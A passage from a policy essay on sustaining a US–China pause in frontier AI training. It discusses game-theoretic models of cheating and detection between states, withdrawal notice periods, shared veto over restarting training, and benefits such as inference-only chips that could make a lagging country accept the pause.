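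Greater danger can make an agreement harder to sustain. The game puts the risk from racing at 40%, while Gan's simulation puts it at 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race, and a follower that knew this would have no reason to fear detection. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. With these risks, the agreement could hold from about month 6 to month 10. The game also leaves out false alarms, private intelligence and the secrets that inspections reveal. Those secrets, which are Coe and Vaynman's concern, would lower the ceiling on monitoring further.

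The direction of the result is much more reliable than the date. As long as compute grows during a pause, the time available to respond to cheating gets shorter, so a treaty that sets one inspection schedule for ten years will be too strict at the start or too lax at the end.

### Why would a follower agree to stay behind?

A joint pause would leave China behind for as long as it lasted. China would gain some safety, since the United States could not pull further ahead, but it would still want to know when the pause would end, who would decide that, and what it would get in the meantime. The states that agreed in 1968 to forgo nuclear weapons accepted a disarmament promise with no deadline and had little leverage afterward.

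Finke recommends a fixed period. The parties would create a new organization at the start, which would spend the period working out the conditions for safely raising the limit on training. A fixed period is better for a follower than a promise to continue until experts agree that AI is safe, because the leader's experts might never agree. But developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the last months preparing to race, and companies would lobby over the renewal.

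Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, slightly longer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. He bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. The emergency he has in mind is a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to draw level. Scher and colleagues think a US–China deal without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. The notice period would mainly serve to warn the follower, because a leader that wanted to resume openly would have to announce it first. But the follower couldn't match the leader's compute in four months, so notice wouldn't protect it from falling further behind.

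The country that is behind may worry more about the end of a pause than about the pause itself. If computing power accumulates unused, capability could jump very suddenly once the limits end, a warning that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) attributes to the AI Futures Project. The country with the most chips would gain the most. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that people who foresaw the jump might keep extending the pause to avoid it, which would keep China behind indefinitely.

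Raising the limit in small steps, as Finke envisages, would reduce both dangers. The two countries could also share control of each step. A report described in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* suggests dividing a "start switch" for AI training among several parties, so that any of them could veto a risky run. Neither government could then resume alone, but the leading country could block the restart forever. China should therefore ask for a default schedule under which the limit rises on set dates unless both countries vote to delay it.

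The remaining inducement is to offer benefits during the pause. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes using access to advanced chips to attract members and barring imports by states without certified regulation. Plan A goes further and lets many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*. This answers, better than anything else in the three plans, the complaint that a pause protects the American lead.

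Closing the compute gap between the US and China would make cheating harder to respond to. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader. As a result, an agreement between sides with equal compute never starts at the original monitoring cost, though it could if that cost were halved. Closing the gap is therefore reasonable only after verification costs have fallen enough, and a plan that promised China parity on a fixed date would risk granting it before then.

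Compensation that doesn't help the follower train models avoids this problem. Suppose the agreement gave the follower an extra benefit worth 0.1 in Gan's game, a fifteenth of what it already gains by cooperating. If the leader gave up nothing to provide this, the agreement would last until about month 24 instead of 18.9. If the leader had to give up the same amount, it would last until about month 22. But if the leader had to give up 0.3, it would have so little left to gain that it would be tempted to cheat, and the agreement could not start. These figures are additions to Gan's and depend on the same invented values, but they suggest that the best benefits are those that require the leader to give up little.

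A pause could give China a real share in decisions. The council that Scher and colleagues propose begins with only the United States and China, so Beijing would have a say in setting the limits, which it doesn't have over American chip controls. A pause could also give China access to inference-only chips. These would let Chinese companies serve far more customers without making it much easier to train a new frontier model. Washington could therefore let American companies sell them freely and earn money from the sales, while keeping its controls on training chips. China could ask to make such chips in its own factories, under inspection, to avoid depending on a foreign supplier.
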